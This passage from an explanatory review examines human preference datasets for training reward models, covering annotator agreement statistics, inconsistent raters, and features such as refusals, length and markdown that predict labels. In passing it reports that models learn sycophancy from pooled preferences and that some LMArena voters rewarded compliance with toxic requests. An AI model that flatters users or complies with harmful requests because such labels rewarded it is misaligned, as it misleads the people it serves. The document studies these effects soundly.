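
of the pairs. The annotators actually agreed on 59%, so kappa is (0.59 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.36. Dsouza and Kovatchev report 0.40, because they use a weighted version that gives partial credit when only one annotator has a preference.

If annotators had only two options and chose each half the time, they would agree by chance 50% of the time, and the same 59% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.18. If the *Safe RLHF* annotators chose this way, their 69.0% agreement on helpfulness would give a kappa of 0.38, and their 61.7% agreement on the combined judgment would give 0.23. The two groups' agreement beyond chance would then be similar on helpfulness and quality, even though their raw agreement differs by ten percentage points.

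The HelpSteer papers measure agreement between annotators with a quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Suppose one annotator grades four pairs of responses as 3, −3, 1 and −1, and another grades them as 3, −3, −1 and 1, where the sign shows which response is preferred. They prefer the same response in only two of the four pairs, so kappa for the choice alone is 0. But the weighted kappa for their grades is 0.8, because the two disagreements are between slight preferences. The weighted kappa fairly summarises how close the grades are, but a reward model trained only on which response won would learn from labels that agree no better than chance.

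The correlation between these two annotators' grades is also 0.8. In other cases the measures differ, because correlation is unaffected by a constant gap between two people's scores. If one person scores three responses 10, 20 and 30 and another scores them 60, 70 and 80, the correlation is a perfect 1, although they may disagree about whether any of the responses is acceptable.

The table lists the main figures for each set of labels. Two figures are comparable only if they use the same measure and the same kind of label.

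| Labels | Agreement | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness | 69.0% | Raw agreement |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety | 66.5% | Raw agreement |
| *Safe RLHF*, combined judgment | 61.7% | Raw agreement |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, crowdworkers and quality control team | 85.1% | Raw agreement, after advice from GPT-4 |
| HH-RLHF pairs, new preferences | 59% | Raw agreement, with a "no preference" option |
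| HelpSteer2-Preference, before filtering | 0.489 | Quadratic-weighted kappa |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, after filtering | 0.878 | Quadratic-weighted kappa |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, after filtering | 0.890 | Quadratic-weighted kappa |

The HelpSteer2-Preference rows show how much filtering affects kappa, which was 0.489 before any filtering. Wang and colleagues then kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs in which even those were more than two points apart. This raised kappa to 0.843, and leaving out ties raised it to 0.878.

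Suppose five annotators grade a pair −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3. The procedure keeps the first three grades, which are nearly identical, although two of the five annotators preferred the other response. Similarly, when Dsouza and Kovatchev dropped the 13% of pairs on which their annotators disagreed most, the weighted kappa for graded preferences rose from 0.43 to 0.72.

Wang and colleagues attribute the high figure for HelpSteer3-Preference to strict recruitment and quality control, as well as filtering. All three probably helped, but the earlier dataset suggests that filtering accounts for much of it. Filtered labels may well be better for training, but their kappa measures agreement only among the labels that remain, so it is a poor guide to how often two of the original annotators would agree.

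### Changing the task or the judge

Dsouza and Kovatchev wanted to know whether disagreement comes from the pairs themselves, the annotators or the task. Their annotators judged the same material in two tasks, at different times and in a different order. In one task, they rated each response on its own from 1 to 5. In the other, they compared two responses. The researchers asked about "quality" and deliberately left the word open to interpretation, although their training examples covered helpfulness, harmlessness and factual errors.

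Annotators agreed with each other about equally well whether they rated responses separately or compared them directly. Two annotators agreed on 54% of pairs (weighted kappa 0.38) when the researchers inferred preferences from the separate ratings, and on 59% (0.40) when the annotators compared responses directly. This is evidence against the common belief that comparisons are more reliable than ratings, at least for lightly trained annotators.

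However, the two tasks often produced different labels. An annotator's direct preference matched the one implied by their own ratings on only 60% of pairs, and the correlation between graded versions of the two preferences was 0.55. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the tasks may measure different things, or different aspects of the same thing.

The correlation in HelpSteer2-Preference was much higher, at 0.90. This is probably because annotators compared the responses right after rating them and tried to be consistent, and because averaging over several people removed some noise. Converting ratings into preferences may therefore be safer when the ratings are averages than when they come from one person.

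Annotators also found different pairs difficult in each task. Dsouza and Kovatchev called a pair ambiguous if two annotators' scores were at least three points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous pairs in the two tasks was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a filter that removes disputed pairs would remove different ones depending on how the researchers asked the question.

Language models agreed with one another more than the human annotators did. The models' choice of the better response correlated moderately with the human choice, but they agreed little with people about how much better it was. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the high agreement among models may reflect shared biases and a lack of diversity. A dataset labeled by several models could therefore look more reliable than one labeled by people without being closer to what people want.

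Training also makes a difference. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared highly educated, specially trained annotators with annotators hired from the general public. Both groups judged 209 pairs of responses on subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics, and could call the responses equal. They gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and preferred opposite responses on only 4.5%. In the other 25.5%, one group preferred a response and the other called the two equal, so a dataset that excludes ties would hide most of their disagreement.

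Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge 85 pairs, most of which the two groups had labeled differently. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 64% of the pairs and with the public on 44%. Yan and colleagues present the 64% as a drop from the 70% agreement between people, but this comparison puts GPT-4 at a disadvantage because most of its pairs were disputed. On those pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the experts more often than the public did.

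### Raters who contradict themselves

Comparing different annotators does not show whether each has a stable opinion, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for PRISM participants who had scored the same or very similar content more than once. They found 136 pairs of very similar items with scores at least 15 points apart, about a fifth of the similar pairs they examined. In 44 of these, the prompt, response and model were identical, yet the scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average gap of 35.

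The researchers then sorted the 44 cases by their likely cause:

- They classed 25 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers that people give without having a real opinion. One participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100.
- In 14 cases (32%), they thought the participant had constructed a preference on the spot, based on whatever came to mind. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
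- They attributed 4 cases (9%) to problems with the task, such as inattention. One response that only repeated the user's prompt got 47 the first time and 1 the second.
- The remaining case seemed to reflect a genuine but unsettled opinion about whether an AI should agree with a political statement.

Ghafouri and colleagues selected only cases with large gaps, so the 57% does not mean that most PRISM ratings are meaningless. The classification is also their own, and it depends partly on the assumption that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. They classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes, which largely follows from that assumption. Some of these cases may instead reflect the fact that PRISM participants saw responses next to competing ones. A plain greeting might deserve a high score beside a broken response and a lower one beside a warmer greeting.

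The second test by Ghafouri and colleagues used harm ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 US participants scored the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (most harmful). The participants were rating users' requests, not AI responses. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent apart from wording. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, one participant gave a score of 100 to one request to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems and 0 to the other version.

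The averages for each pair help explain these gaps. For two questions about analysing an app's security, 22.2% of participants had gaps of over 30 points, but the averages were almost identical, at 48.2 and 49.3. The individual differences went in both directions and cancelled out, as random errors would. For the reactor prompts, 24.2% had large gaps, and the averages also differed, at 79.6 and 64.7. Many participants thus reacted to the wording in the same way, so adding more participants would not remove the difference. They may have noticed something the researchers considered unimportant, such as the explicit instruction to ignore alarms.

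The researchers used four other pairs in which they thought one prompt was clearly worse. In 7.9% of 392 comparisons, a participant scored the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher. One person gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Those scores look like a mistake. The percentages are only rough because there were seven pairs in total and one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent or worse.

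Inconsistent raters can also change the final labels. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random selections of that person's scores. People whose scores varied less gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others would make the dataset stricter as well as less noisy. But this measure of inconsistency is imperfect because Li and colleagues deliberately included both mild and severe prompts, and someone who carefully distinguishes between them will have more varied scores within a theme.

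Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect on labels by simulating panels of five raters and counting a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but that figure seems to be the sum of two separate tests in their appendix. Compared with using all raters, panels of the more consistent raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels of the less consistent raters changed it on 11. Filtering out inconsistent raters would then change about 11% of the verdicts, which is still a lot for a choice that dataset descriptions may mention only briefly.

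### Consistent raters with different definitions

A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass all of these consistency checks, including the one with reworded questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest detecting such differences in interpretation with differential item functioning, a method from educational testing.

In an exam, the method compares people from different groups who have the same overall ability. If they have different chances of getting a particular question right, that question may measure something else in one of the groups. For preference data, the items would be pairs of responses. Let $P$ be the probability that an annotator prefers the first response in a pair, $s$ their score on a set of other pairs (for instance, how often they choose the response that most people prefer), and $g$ their group, coded 0 or 1. A simple version of the test fits

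$$\log \frac{P}{1 - P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s + \beta_2 g$$

If $\beta_2$ is clearly different from zero, the groups judge that pair differently even when their scores on the other pairs are the same.

Suppose a user writes about a death in the family, and one response offers sympathy while the other lists the paperwork. Among nurses and accountants with the same scores on ordinary questions, 80% of the nurses but only 40% of the accountants prefer the sympathy. The difference in log-odds, $\beta_2$, is about 1.8. If the same gap appears whenever one response is supportive and the other informative, the two groups probably apply "helpful" differently.

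The test requires many people from each group to judge the same pairs, which rules out HH-RLHF, where normally only one worker labeled each conversation. Researchers also need to know which groups to compare, but people who read "helpful" as "informative" may not share a profession or nationality. If the groups understand "helpful" differently on most of the pairs, the matching score is unreliable.

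A positive result also leaves open whether the nurses understand the word "helpful" differently or understand it in the same way but value sympathy more. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they interpret the criteria. Their most thorough set of checks includes these interviews and differential item functioning, and would raise the cost of annotation by at least 50%.

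### Demographic differences

PluriHarms is well suited to comparing groups because everyone rated the same prompts. Li and colleagues found that people who had experienced more online toxicity or used social media more gave higher harm scores. Participants who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower scores. Race, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion had no significant effect on their own.

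These effects were small, and much smaller than those of the prompts. Demographic and psychological traits together explained 2.3% of the variance in scores, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved child harm, explained 27.3%. Li and colleagues point out that their study deliberately included very different prompts, which limits how much variance traits can explain.

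Some groups also reacted differently to particular topics, which is the kind of pattern that analyses of differential item functioning are used to detect. Race, sexual orientation and political affiliation each affected how much child harm raised a person's score. These effects were also small.

Demographics do not seem to identify careless raters either. Ghafouri and colleagues found that, in both PRISM and PluriHarms, participants' backgrounds explained almost none of the differences in how consistently they rated. Excluding a demographic group would therefore not fix the labels, even if it were acceptable.

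All participants in PluriHarms were in the US, so its small effects do not show that annotators' nationality is unimportant. PKU-SafeRLHF used annotators in Beijing, but comparing the two groups properly would require people in both countries to judge the same pairs under the same instructions.

### Error or a difference of values

Researchers often treat disagreement between annotators as error, which they can reduce by averaging more labels or removing careless annotators. Others argue that much of it reflects real differences in what people value. Li and colleagues take this view, and found that safety models predicted harm ratings better when adjusted to individual raters. That would be hard to explain if raters differed only because of random mistakes.

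If disagreement came mainly from stable personal values, people should repeat their own judgments much more reliably than they match anyone else's. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, the weighted kappa was 0.50 between an annotator's own preferences on the two tasks, and 0.40 between two annotators on the direct comparison. The gap leaves some room for personal values, but suggests that much of the disagreement on these HH-RLHF pairs comes from individuals judging inconsistently. The change of task probably lowered the 0.50, so repeating exactly the same task would be a fairer test.

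How much of the disagreement comes from error and how much from differing values probably depends on the content. When someone gives the same greeting three different scores, error is the natural explanation. Differing values are more plausible where two qualities conflict. In *Safe RLHF*, agreement was lowest when annotators had to weigh safety against helpfulness, which careful people can do differently. But the combined task may also just have been more confusing.

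If labelers disagree because some make errors, those errors limit the accuracy that even a perfect reward model can reach, and collecting more labels per pair would help. If they disagree because they have different values, more labels only give a better estimate of the majority's view, and developers would need to record who preferred which response.

Wang and colleagues drop strongly disputed pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference because the task may have been too subjective or the annotators may have missed something important. This removes bad labels where some annotators missed a factual error. It also removes pairs where annotators disagreed about whether a helpful assistant should ask questions before giving advice, which are evidence that "helpful" has more than one meaning.

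## Which response features the labels reward

When researchers drop disputed pairs, they lose evidence about what the judges prefer. Labels also can't show whether judges prefer a feature if the two responses in each pair never differ on it.

Judges may also favour features that no rubric mentions, such as bold headings. Researchers can look for these preferences in the finished dataset by checking which differences between responses predict the label.

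### What the responses allow a label to express

Movva and colleagues extracted the main differences between paired responses in PRISM, which used 21 models, and in Community Alignment, which used one.

In 23% of PRISM pairs, one response gives an informative answer of several sentences, while the other refuses or briefly acknowledges the prompt. Other pairs differ in whether a response includes the phrase "As an AI" or says anything of substance about abortion, religion or Israel and Palestine. In Community Alignment, the differences include whether a response recommends luxury options, eco-friendly options or places off the tourist trail. None of the 31 features that the researchers could reliably describe in this dataset concerns refusing.

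This kind of check needs only the responses, so a developer can run it before paying anyone for labels.

### From pairs of responses to named features

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Stanford Human Preferences (from Reddit), PKU-SafeRLHF and the preference data for the Tulu 3 models. They removed non-English prompts and questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. Their results therefore apply to conversations where taste matters more than it does in many real uses.

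The method has four steps, and the first three ignore the labels.

**Embedding differences.** A language model turns each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Subtracting response B's embedding from response A's gives $e_\Delta = e_A - e_B$, which contains information about how the two responses differ, but not in a form people can interpret.

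**A sparse autoencoder.** This is a small neural network that rewrites each difference in terms of a few recurring features and then tries to reconstruct the original from them. In simplified form,

$$z = \text{sparse}(W e_\Delta), \qquad \hat{e}_\Delta = V z$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and $V$ to bring $\hat{e}_\Delta$ close to $e_\Delta$. The list $z$ has 32 entries, one per feature. The "sparse" step keeps the largest entries, about four per pair, and sets the rest to zero. An entry is positive if response A has more of the feature and negative if B does. In the wine stain example, if A is the list of steps and B is the clarifying question, a feature for direct advice might be strongly positive, while a feature for jokes would be zero.

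For each feature, GPT-5 receives five pairs in which the feature is especially strong and describes in plain language what distinguishes the responses. A smaller model then uses the description to judge 300 other pairs. The researchers keep a feature only if those judgments correlate significantly with the feature's actual values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.

**Regression on the labels.** For each feature $j$, the researchers fit

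$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

where $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Including $\ell$ prevents a feature such as "gives a detailed explanation" from getting credit just because detailed responses are longer.

The reported change in win rate is response A's predicted chance of winning when A has more of the feature minus its chance when B has more. Since the order of the responses is random, a change of $\Delta$ means that the response with more of the feature wins about $(1 + \Delta)/2$ of the pairs in which the two differ on it. A change of −31 points therefore corresponds to a win rate of about 35%, and +19 points to about 60%.

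### How well the features predict the labels

Movva and colleagues also used all the features together to predict labels, and compared these predictions with those of reward models trained on the same data. They measured both by AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a random pair that response A won than to a random pair that A lost. Chance is 0.5. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward models 0.766. The features achieved 67% of the reward models' improvement over chance, averaging the ratios from each dataset.

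The average covers a wide range of results. On LMArena, the features did almost as well as the reward model (0.700 against 0.716). On HH-RLHF they did much worse (0.587 against 0.789), so the list of features leaves out most of what a reward model learns from that dataset.

One likely reason is that the features describe responses without their prompts. Movva and colleagues analysed the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF together. Refusing is usually a good response to a request for help with a burglary and a bad one to a request for a recipe, so a feature that records only the refusal averages two opposite effects. When the researchers let an embedding-based predictor account for how prompts and responses interact, its AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674. This gain was larger than the average across datasets, but the AUC was still well below the reward model's.

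The features seem to capture some of people's reasons for preferring a response. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations mentioned at least one of the response pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for the same number of inactive features.

However, the descriptions are only approximate. On average, a feature's values had a correlation of 0.33 with judgments based on its description. On LMArena, avoiding sexual descriptions lowers the win rate by 14 points, but a different feature, described as producing explicit content instead of refusing, raises it by only 1 point. Movva and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as a starting point and reading the pairs themselves.

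They also warn that the features correlate with the labels but may not have caused anyone's choice. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators identify as politically centre or left. Judging by the pairs, the annotators probably disliked irrelevant mentions of sustainability. When a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, for example, one response described a classic tuxedo and the other told the user to put sustainability first and rent something. A reward model can learn from any feature that predicts the label, so it could still learn to penalise any mention of the environment, even in answers to questions about the environment.

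### Opposite preferences in different datasets

The table lists some of the larger or more revealing effects. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the feature is active.

| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
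| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Replies briefly, without explanation or guidance | −28 | 16% |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of refusing or briefly acknowledging | +44 | 23% |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Reddit | Gives concise, direct advice | +31 | 19% |
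| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |

The datasets conflict most clearly over refusals. In the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, Movva and colleagues found that one response had correctly refused a toxic request and the other had often complied. Voters overwhelmingly picked the one that complied. In HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, by contrast, complying with harmful requests lowers the win rate. By the conversion above, a response that fulfils a harmful request wins about 33% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. The effect is fairly weak in HH-RLHF, at least when its two parts are combined, since a response that engages with a violent or illegal request still wins about 43% of the time.

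The people, prompts and instructions differed between the two datasets, and any of these differences could reverse the effect, so the figures do not show that the judges would disagree about the same request. LMArena voters wrote their own prompts and presumably wanted an answer. HH-RLHF workers on the harmlessness task were trying to provoke harmful responses and had instructions to mark the worse one. The published LMArena examples are mostly sexual or grotesque fiction, whereas the HH-RLHF feature concerns violence and crime. An LMArena voter who wanted a lurid story and picked the response that told one followed the site's only instruction, although Movva and colleagues treat the LMArena labels as errors that developers should correct.

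The labels in PKU-SafeRLHF reward more than refusal. Movva and colleagues used a version of the dataset that combines several judgments into one label. In that version, replies without explanation do badly, while reflective, essay-style responses gain 10 points and responses that recommend formal or institutional measures gain 8. The best response to a dangerous request therefore seems to be one that declines at some length and suggests a lawful alternative, which fits the dataset's published examples.

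PRISM participants also wanted something between responses that asserted definite opinions, which they disliked (−8), and responses that declined to express any opinion on controversial topics, which they disliked more (−14). A reward model that learned only "avoid opinions" or "give opinions" from these labels would often be wrong.

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so features with similar descriptions in different datasets may not match exactly. To make a fairer comparison, Movva and colleagues chose 12 general features and had GPT-5 mini mark which response in a pair showed each feature more, using 10,000 random pairs per dataset. Some effects still differed in direction between datasets. Flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly favour an informal tone, but PRISM participants dislike it more than any of the other 11 features.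 A critical stance that emphasises harms does well on Reddit and badly in Community Alignment.

Reddit and LMArena thus tend to be on one side, with HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment on the other. The first two collected votes from people using a website, while the other three recruited participants for a study or a labeling job, so the difference may arise because people judge differently when nobody has given them a task. But the responses differ too. A joke by a Reddit user may be funnier than one by a language model from 2022, and GPT-5 mini recorded only which response joked more. The Reddit effects are also modest. In the original analysis, answering with a joke instead of detailed guidance adds only 3 points on Reddit, a win rate of about 52%.

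Direct answers that stay on topic do well across the datasets, and this is probably the largest part of what the "helpful" labels have in common. Anthropic told HH-RLHF workers that drawing out useful information counts as help, but responses that gave advice instead of asking for clarification still gained 7 points, so the list of steps for the wine stain would have a slight advantage in that dataset. Perhaps the clarifying questions in these pairs were mostly unnecessary, like the one about the dog and the cat in Anthropic's worked example. A reward model might still learn to penalize questions and uncertainty in general.

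### Length

Movva and colleagues held length constant, but a reward model can use it. Le and colleagues measured how often the chosen response is the longer one in six datasets. The table gives average lengths in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

| Dataset | Label | Prompt length | Chosen response length | Chosen response is longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpful part | Helpfulness | 162 | 56 | 59% |
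| HelpSteer3-Preference | Helpfulness | 565 | 389 | 56% |
| UltraFeedback | Helpfulness | 182 | 275 | 56% |
| HH-RLHF, harmless part | Harmlessness | 149 | 38 | 43% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 61 | 82 | 38% |
| RAIL | Harmlessness | 137 | 47 | 34% |

A rule that always picks the longer response would be right on 56% to 59% of the helpfulness pairs. Le and colleagues' larger Llama reward models, trained and tested on the same helpfulness dataset, got 73% to 79% right. Judges do prefer longer responses, but that preference explains only a small part of their labels.

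Always choosing the longer response would be right on only 34% to 43% of the harmlessness pairs, probably because a one-sentence refusal is both safer and shorter than a set of instructions. Reliance on length can push a mostly correct model's accuracy below 50%, which random label noise cannot do. A reward model that learned from a helpfulness dataset to favour longer responses could therefore do worse than chance on a harmlessness dataset without any disagreement about what is harmful.

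Length can also make datasets look more alike than they are. Always picking the shorter response would match the label on up to 62% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and up to 66% of RAIL pairs. A reward model trained on one could score above chance on the other by favouring shorter responses, even if the two datasets define harm differently.

The direction of the length effect depends partly on which label researchers use. Le and colleagues used PKU-SafeRLHF's judgment of which response is safer, and the chosen response is usually shorter. Under the combined label that Movva and colleagues used, brief replies without explanation lose even when length is held constant. These results are compatible because safer responses can be shorter on average while judges still penalise a bare refusal. But two reward models trained on different PKU-SafeRLHF labels could learn quite different things about brevity.

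Chosen responses in HelpSteer3-Preference are also on average about seven times as long as those in the helpful part of HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF, the older dataset, contains few responses this long, so a reward model trained on it has to extrapolate when scoring them.

### Lists and markdown

Formatting has larger effects than length in some datasets. LMArena voters favour markdown (markup for headings, lists and bold text) by 19 points, and the feature is active in nearly half of the pairs. In Community Alignment, using prose instead of lists has the most negative effect of any feature, at −48 points, or a win rate of about 26%. In the Tulu 3 data, a coherent, structured response with lists or steps gains 27 points.

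Movva and colleagues conclude that judges across datasets consistently favour structured formatting, but their appendix is more mixed. In PRISM, a single high-level response without lists gains 5 points. None of the 24 features they describe for HH-RLHF concerns lists or markdown. The chosen responses there average only 56 and 38 tokens, which leaves little room for formatting, so its workers probably had few chances to judge it. A reward model trained on HH-RLHF would score the heavily formatted responses in newer datasets with very little evidence about whether people like the format.

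Differences in quality between models may also explain part of the LMArena effect. Voters there compare many models, and if the better ones use more markdown, markdown will predict wins even if voters don't care about it. But all the responses in Community Alignment come from one model, and the preference for lists is even larger there, so these differences cannot be the whole explanation.

### When style is part of being helpful

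Length and formatting can both help a reader, even though they look like shortcuts. One Community Alignment annotator, who had asked about a bike tour, said the list format made the route easier to read and understand. NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference include formatting and clarity among the criteria, so a judge who prefers the better-formatted response is following the rubric. A judge who prefers a longer response is also following it when the extra words make the answer complete. HelpSteer annotators are told to prefer the shorter of two equally good responses, yet the chosen response in HelpSteer3-Preference is longer in 56% of pairs, presumably because longer responses are more often better.

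A style feature can reasonably be called an artifact when the preference for it persists where it doesn't help the reader. A numbered list, for example, suits a bike route much better than a message of sympathy. If judges favour lists only where they make a response easier to use, their labels are sound, and the reward model has to learn both the preference and when it applies. A model that gives every list the same bonus has learned an artifact even if every label is correct.

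The regressions cannot show which of these is happening, because they estimate one average effect per feature without accounting for the prompt. A better test would be to write the same content as prose and as a list, then ask judges to compare the two versions for different kinds of prompt. If judges still preferred the list for the message of sympathy, they would be rewarding the format whether or not it suited the prompt.

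Some of what the labels reward is also personal taste. Movva and colleagues estimated how much each feature's effect varies between Community Alignment annotators, assuming that individual effects follow a normal distribution. For prose instead of lists, the average coefficient was −0.37, meaning that the average annotator prefers lists. The standard deviation was 0.42, by far the largest of any feature, and an estimated 18% of annotators prefer prose. A reward model that correctly learns the majority's taste will be wrong about what these annotators find helpful. Preference between prose and lists also varies with age, gender and education.

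Preference data can also contain an undesirable pattern even when judges reward content. *The State of HUMAINE* (2026), by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, is based on over 100,000 comparisons. It reports that people favoured substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1, but that models still learn sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, from the pooled preferences.

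### A small common set of preferences?

Other research suggests that human preferences have a simple common structure. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) reports that 21 categories capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences between people. It compares the categories to the small sets of traits psychologists use to describe personality. If nearly everyone judges responses by the same few qualities, the conflicts between datasets might seem superficial.

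Vodrahalli and colleagues started with 18,319 response pairs from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. They showed GPT-4o each pair and the user's choice, and asked for the most likely stylistic reasons for that choice. This produced 4,469 differently worded preferences, which GPT-4o grouped into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the data. Clarity was the most common, in 48% of pairs, followed by thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%).

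The 89% is the share of GPT-4o's 4,469 phrases that belong to one of the 21 categories. It does not measure how many choices the categories predict, and GPT-4o was given the choice before it wrote the reasons. "Clarity" can explain almost any choice after the fact. The list also includes both thoroughness and conciseness, so it can explain a preference for either the longer or the shorter response.

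The researchers did test the reasons on fifty raters, who saw pairs with the original user's choice and could select several explanations from a list of six. The raters selected GPT-4o's explanation over 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" only 8.35% of the time. This shows that the explanations are plausible to outsiders, but not that they were the original users' reasons. A training experiment gives better evidence that at least some categories reflect something in the responses. After the researchers trained models on the pairs labeled "concise", response length fell by 60%.

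Even if the categories are right, they come from a single dataset, and preferences may differ in others. Preferences also vary by topic within that dataset. Users asking about computer science cared mostly about accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and conciseness, and hardly at all about humour, which mattered more in the arts and humanities.

*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to six datasets and found that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of what embeddings can predict about the labels. This is a stronger claim than the 89% figure because it is about predicting choices. But the concepts may differ between datasets, and the same concept can count in favour of a response in one dataset and against it in another.

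A simple model shows how both findings can be true. Suppose that the difference between two responses' scores in dataset $d$ is a weighted sum of their differences on $K$ features:

$$r_d(A) - r_d(B) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{d,k}\,\big(f_k(A) - f_k(B)\big)$$

A small common basis means that $K$ is small and the features $f_k$ are the same in every dataset. Datasets conflict if a feature's weight $w_{d,k}$ is positive in one and negative in another. For example, two groups of judges might both give directness a weight of 1, while one gives humour 0.5 and the other −0.5. Both groups would pick the more direct of two equally funny responses, but they would disagree about two equally direct responses if one was funnier. The two features explain every label in both datasets, yet a reward model trained on one dataset would be wrong about every pair in the other that differs only in humour.

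In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had a language model propose principles that might explain individual choices, such as picking the more polite response. They merged similar principles and kept those that best helped a model reproduce the labels. In one test, they reversed all the labels on 648 pairs labeled by people. A language model given no principles agreed with 34% of the reversed labels. With a short list of principles extracted from half of the pairs, its agreement on the other half rose to 61%. Short lists of principles can therefore partly describe both a set of preferences and its exact opposite.

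How specifically the features are described also matters. Movva and colleagues compared their features with principles from Findeis and colleagues' method, taking the top 10 of each on five datasets. Of their 50 features, 43 significantly predicted labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles, although the principles did better on PKU-SafeRLHF when both sets were included in the same regression. The principles tended to be general, such as addressing the request "with creativity and clarity", and they did not capture LMArena voters' preferences for markdown and for unsafe responses. Descriptions this broad make LMArena and PKU-SafeRLHF look much alike, since few judges would object to clarity. The conflict between the two datasets shows up only when the description specifies whether the response refused.

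The comparison with 12 fixed features tests the two views most directly, because it uses the same features in every dataset and records the direction of each effect. It partly supports both views, since judges in different datasets agree about direct, relevant answers but disagree about humour, informality and criticism. A reward model trained on one dataset should therefore transfer fairly well to pairs from another when only one response answers the question, and badly when both answer it in different tones.

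## What happens when the same pairs are judged again

Public preference datasets have few pairs in common, so researchers can rarely check whether two datasets' judges agree about the same responses. Instead, they usually have someone else rejudge one dataset's pairs, often by a different standard. Because the prompts and responses stay the same, distribution shift cannot explain any disagreement.

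Several other explanations remain. New judges usually differ from the original ones in instructions, background and care all at once, and a changed label doesn't show which judge was right. Ordinary mistakes also produce a surprising amount of disagreement. If two judges share a standard but independently pick the wrong response on shares $e_1$ and $e_2$ of the pairs, they disagree on a share of

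$$e_1(1 - e_2) + e_2(1 - e_1)$$

If the original judges and the new ones each mislabel 21% of pairs, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 33%. So when new judges reverse a third of the labels, about a fifth of the originals may have been wrong. It could also be that a third were wrong and the new judges made no mistakes, or that neither group made mistakes and they wanted different things.

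### The chosen "harmless" responses

Most of this work uses HH-RLHF. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, the auditors read 400 conversations from the harmlessness part to develop categories. They then sorted a random sample of about 4,200 conversations, a tenth of the total, into these categories based on the response that workers had chosen as less harmful. They accepted the workers' ideas of what was harmful and checked mainly whether the assistant refused the request.

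- **Acceptable (11.8%).** The assistant refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. When a user asked why old people are "fragile and dirty", one assistant replied that this sounded unfair and offered to talk about it.
- **Unhelpful (44.5%).** The response was harmless only because the model failed to perform. It produced nonsense, repeated the question or did not understand it. One user asked for a list of perverse words and got a placeholder where a word should have been.
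- **Harmful (43.7%).** The response answered the harmful request or expressed a harmful opinion, but the alternative was worse. In one conversation, a self-described detective asks about pinning a murder on a homeless man. The chosen response asks whether the detective has any homeless friends to pick from. The rejected one suggests accusing the man of an earlier killing too.

The audit shows that a developer who reads "chosen for harmlessness" as "a good way to handle this request" would be wrong about most of the data. These percentages are not the workers' error rates, because workers had to say which of two responses was more harmful, and they may have been right about the detective.

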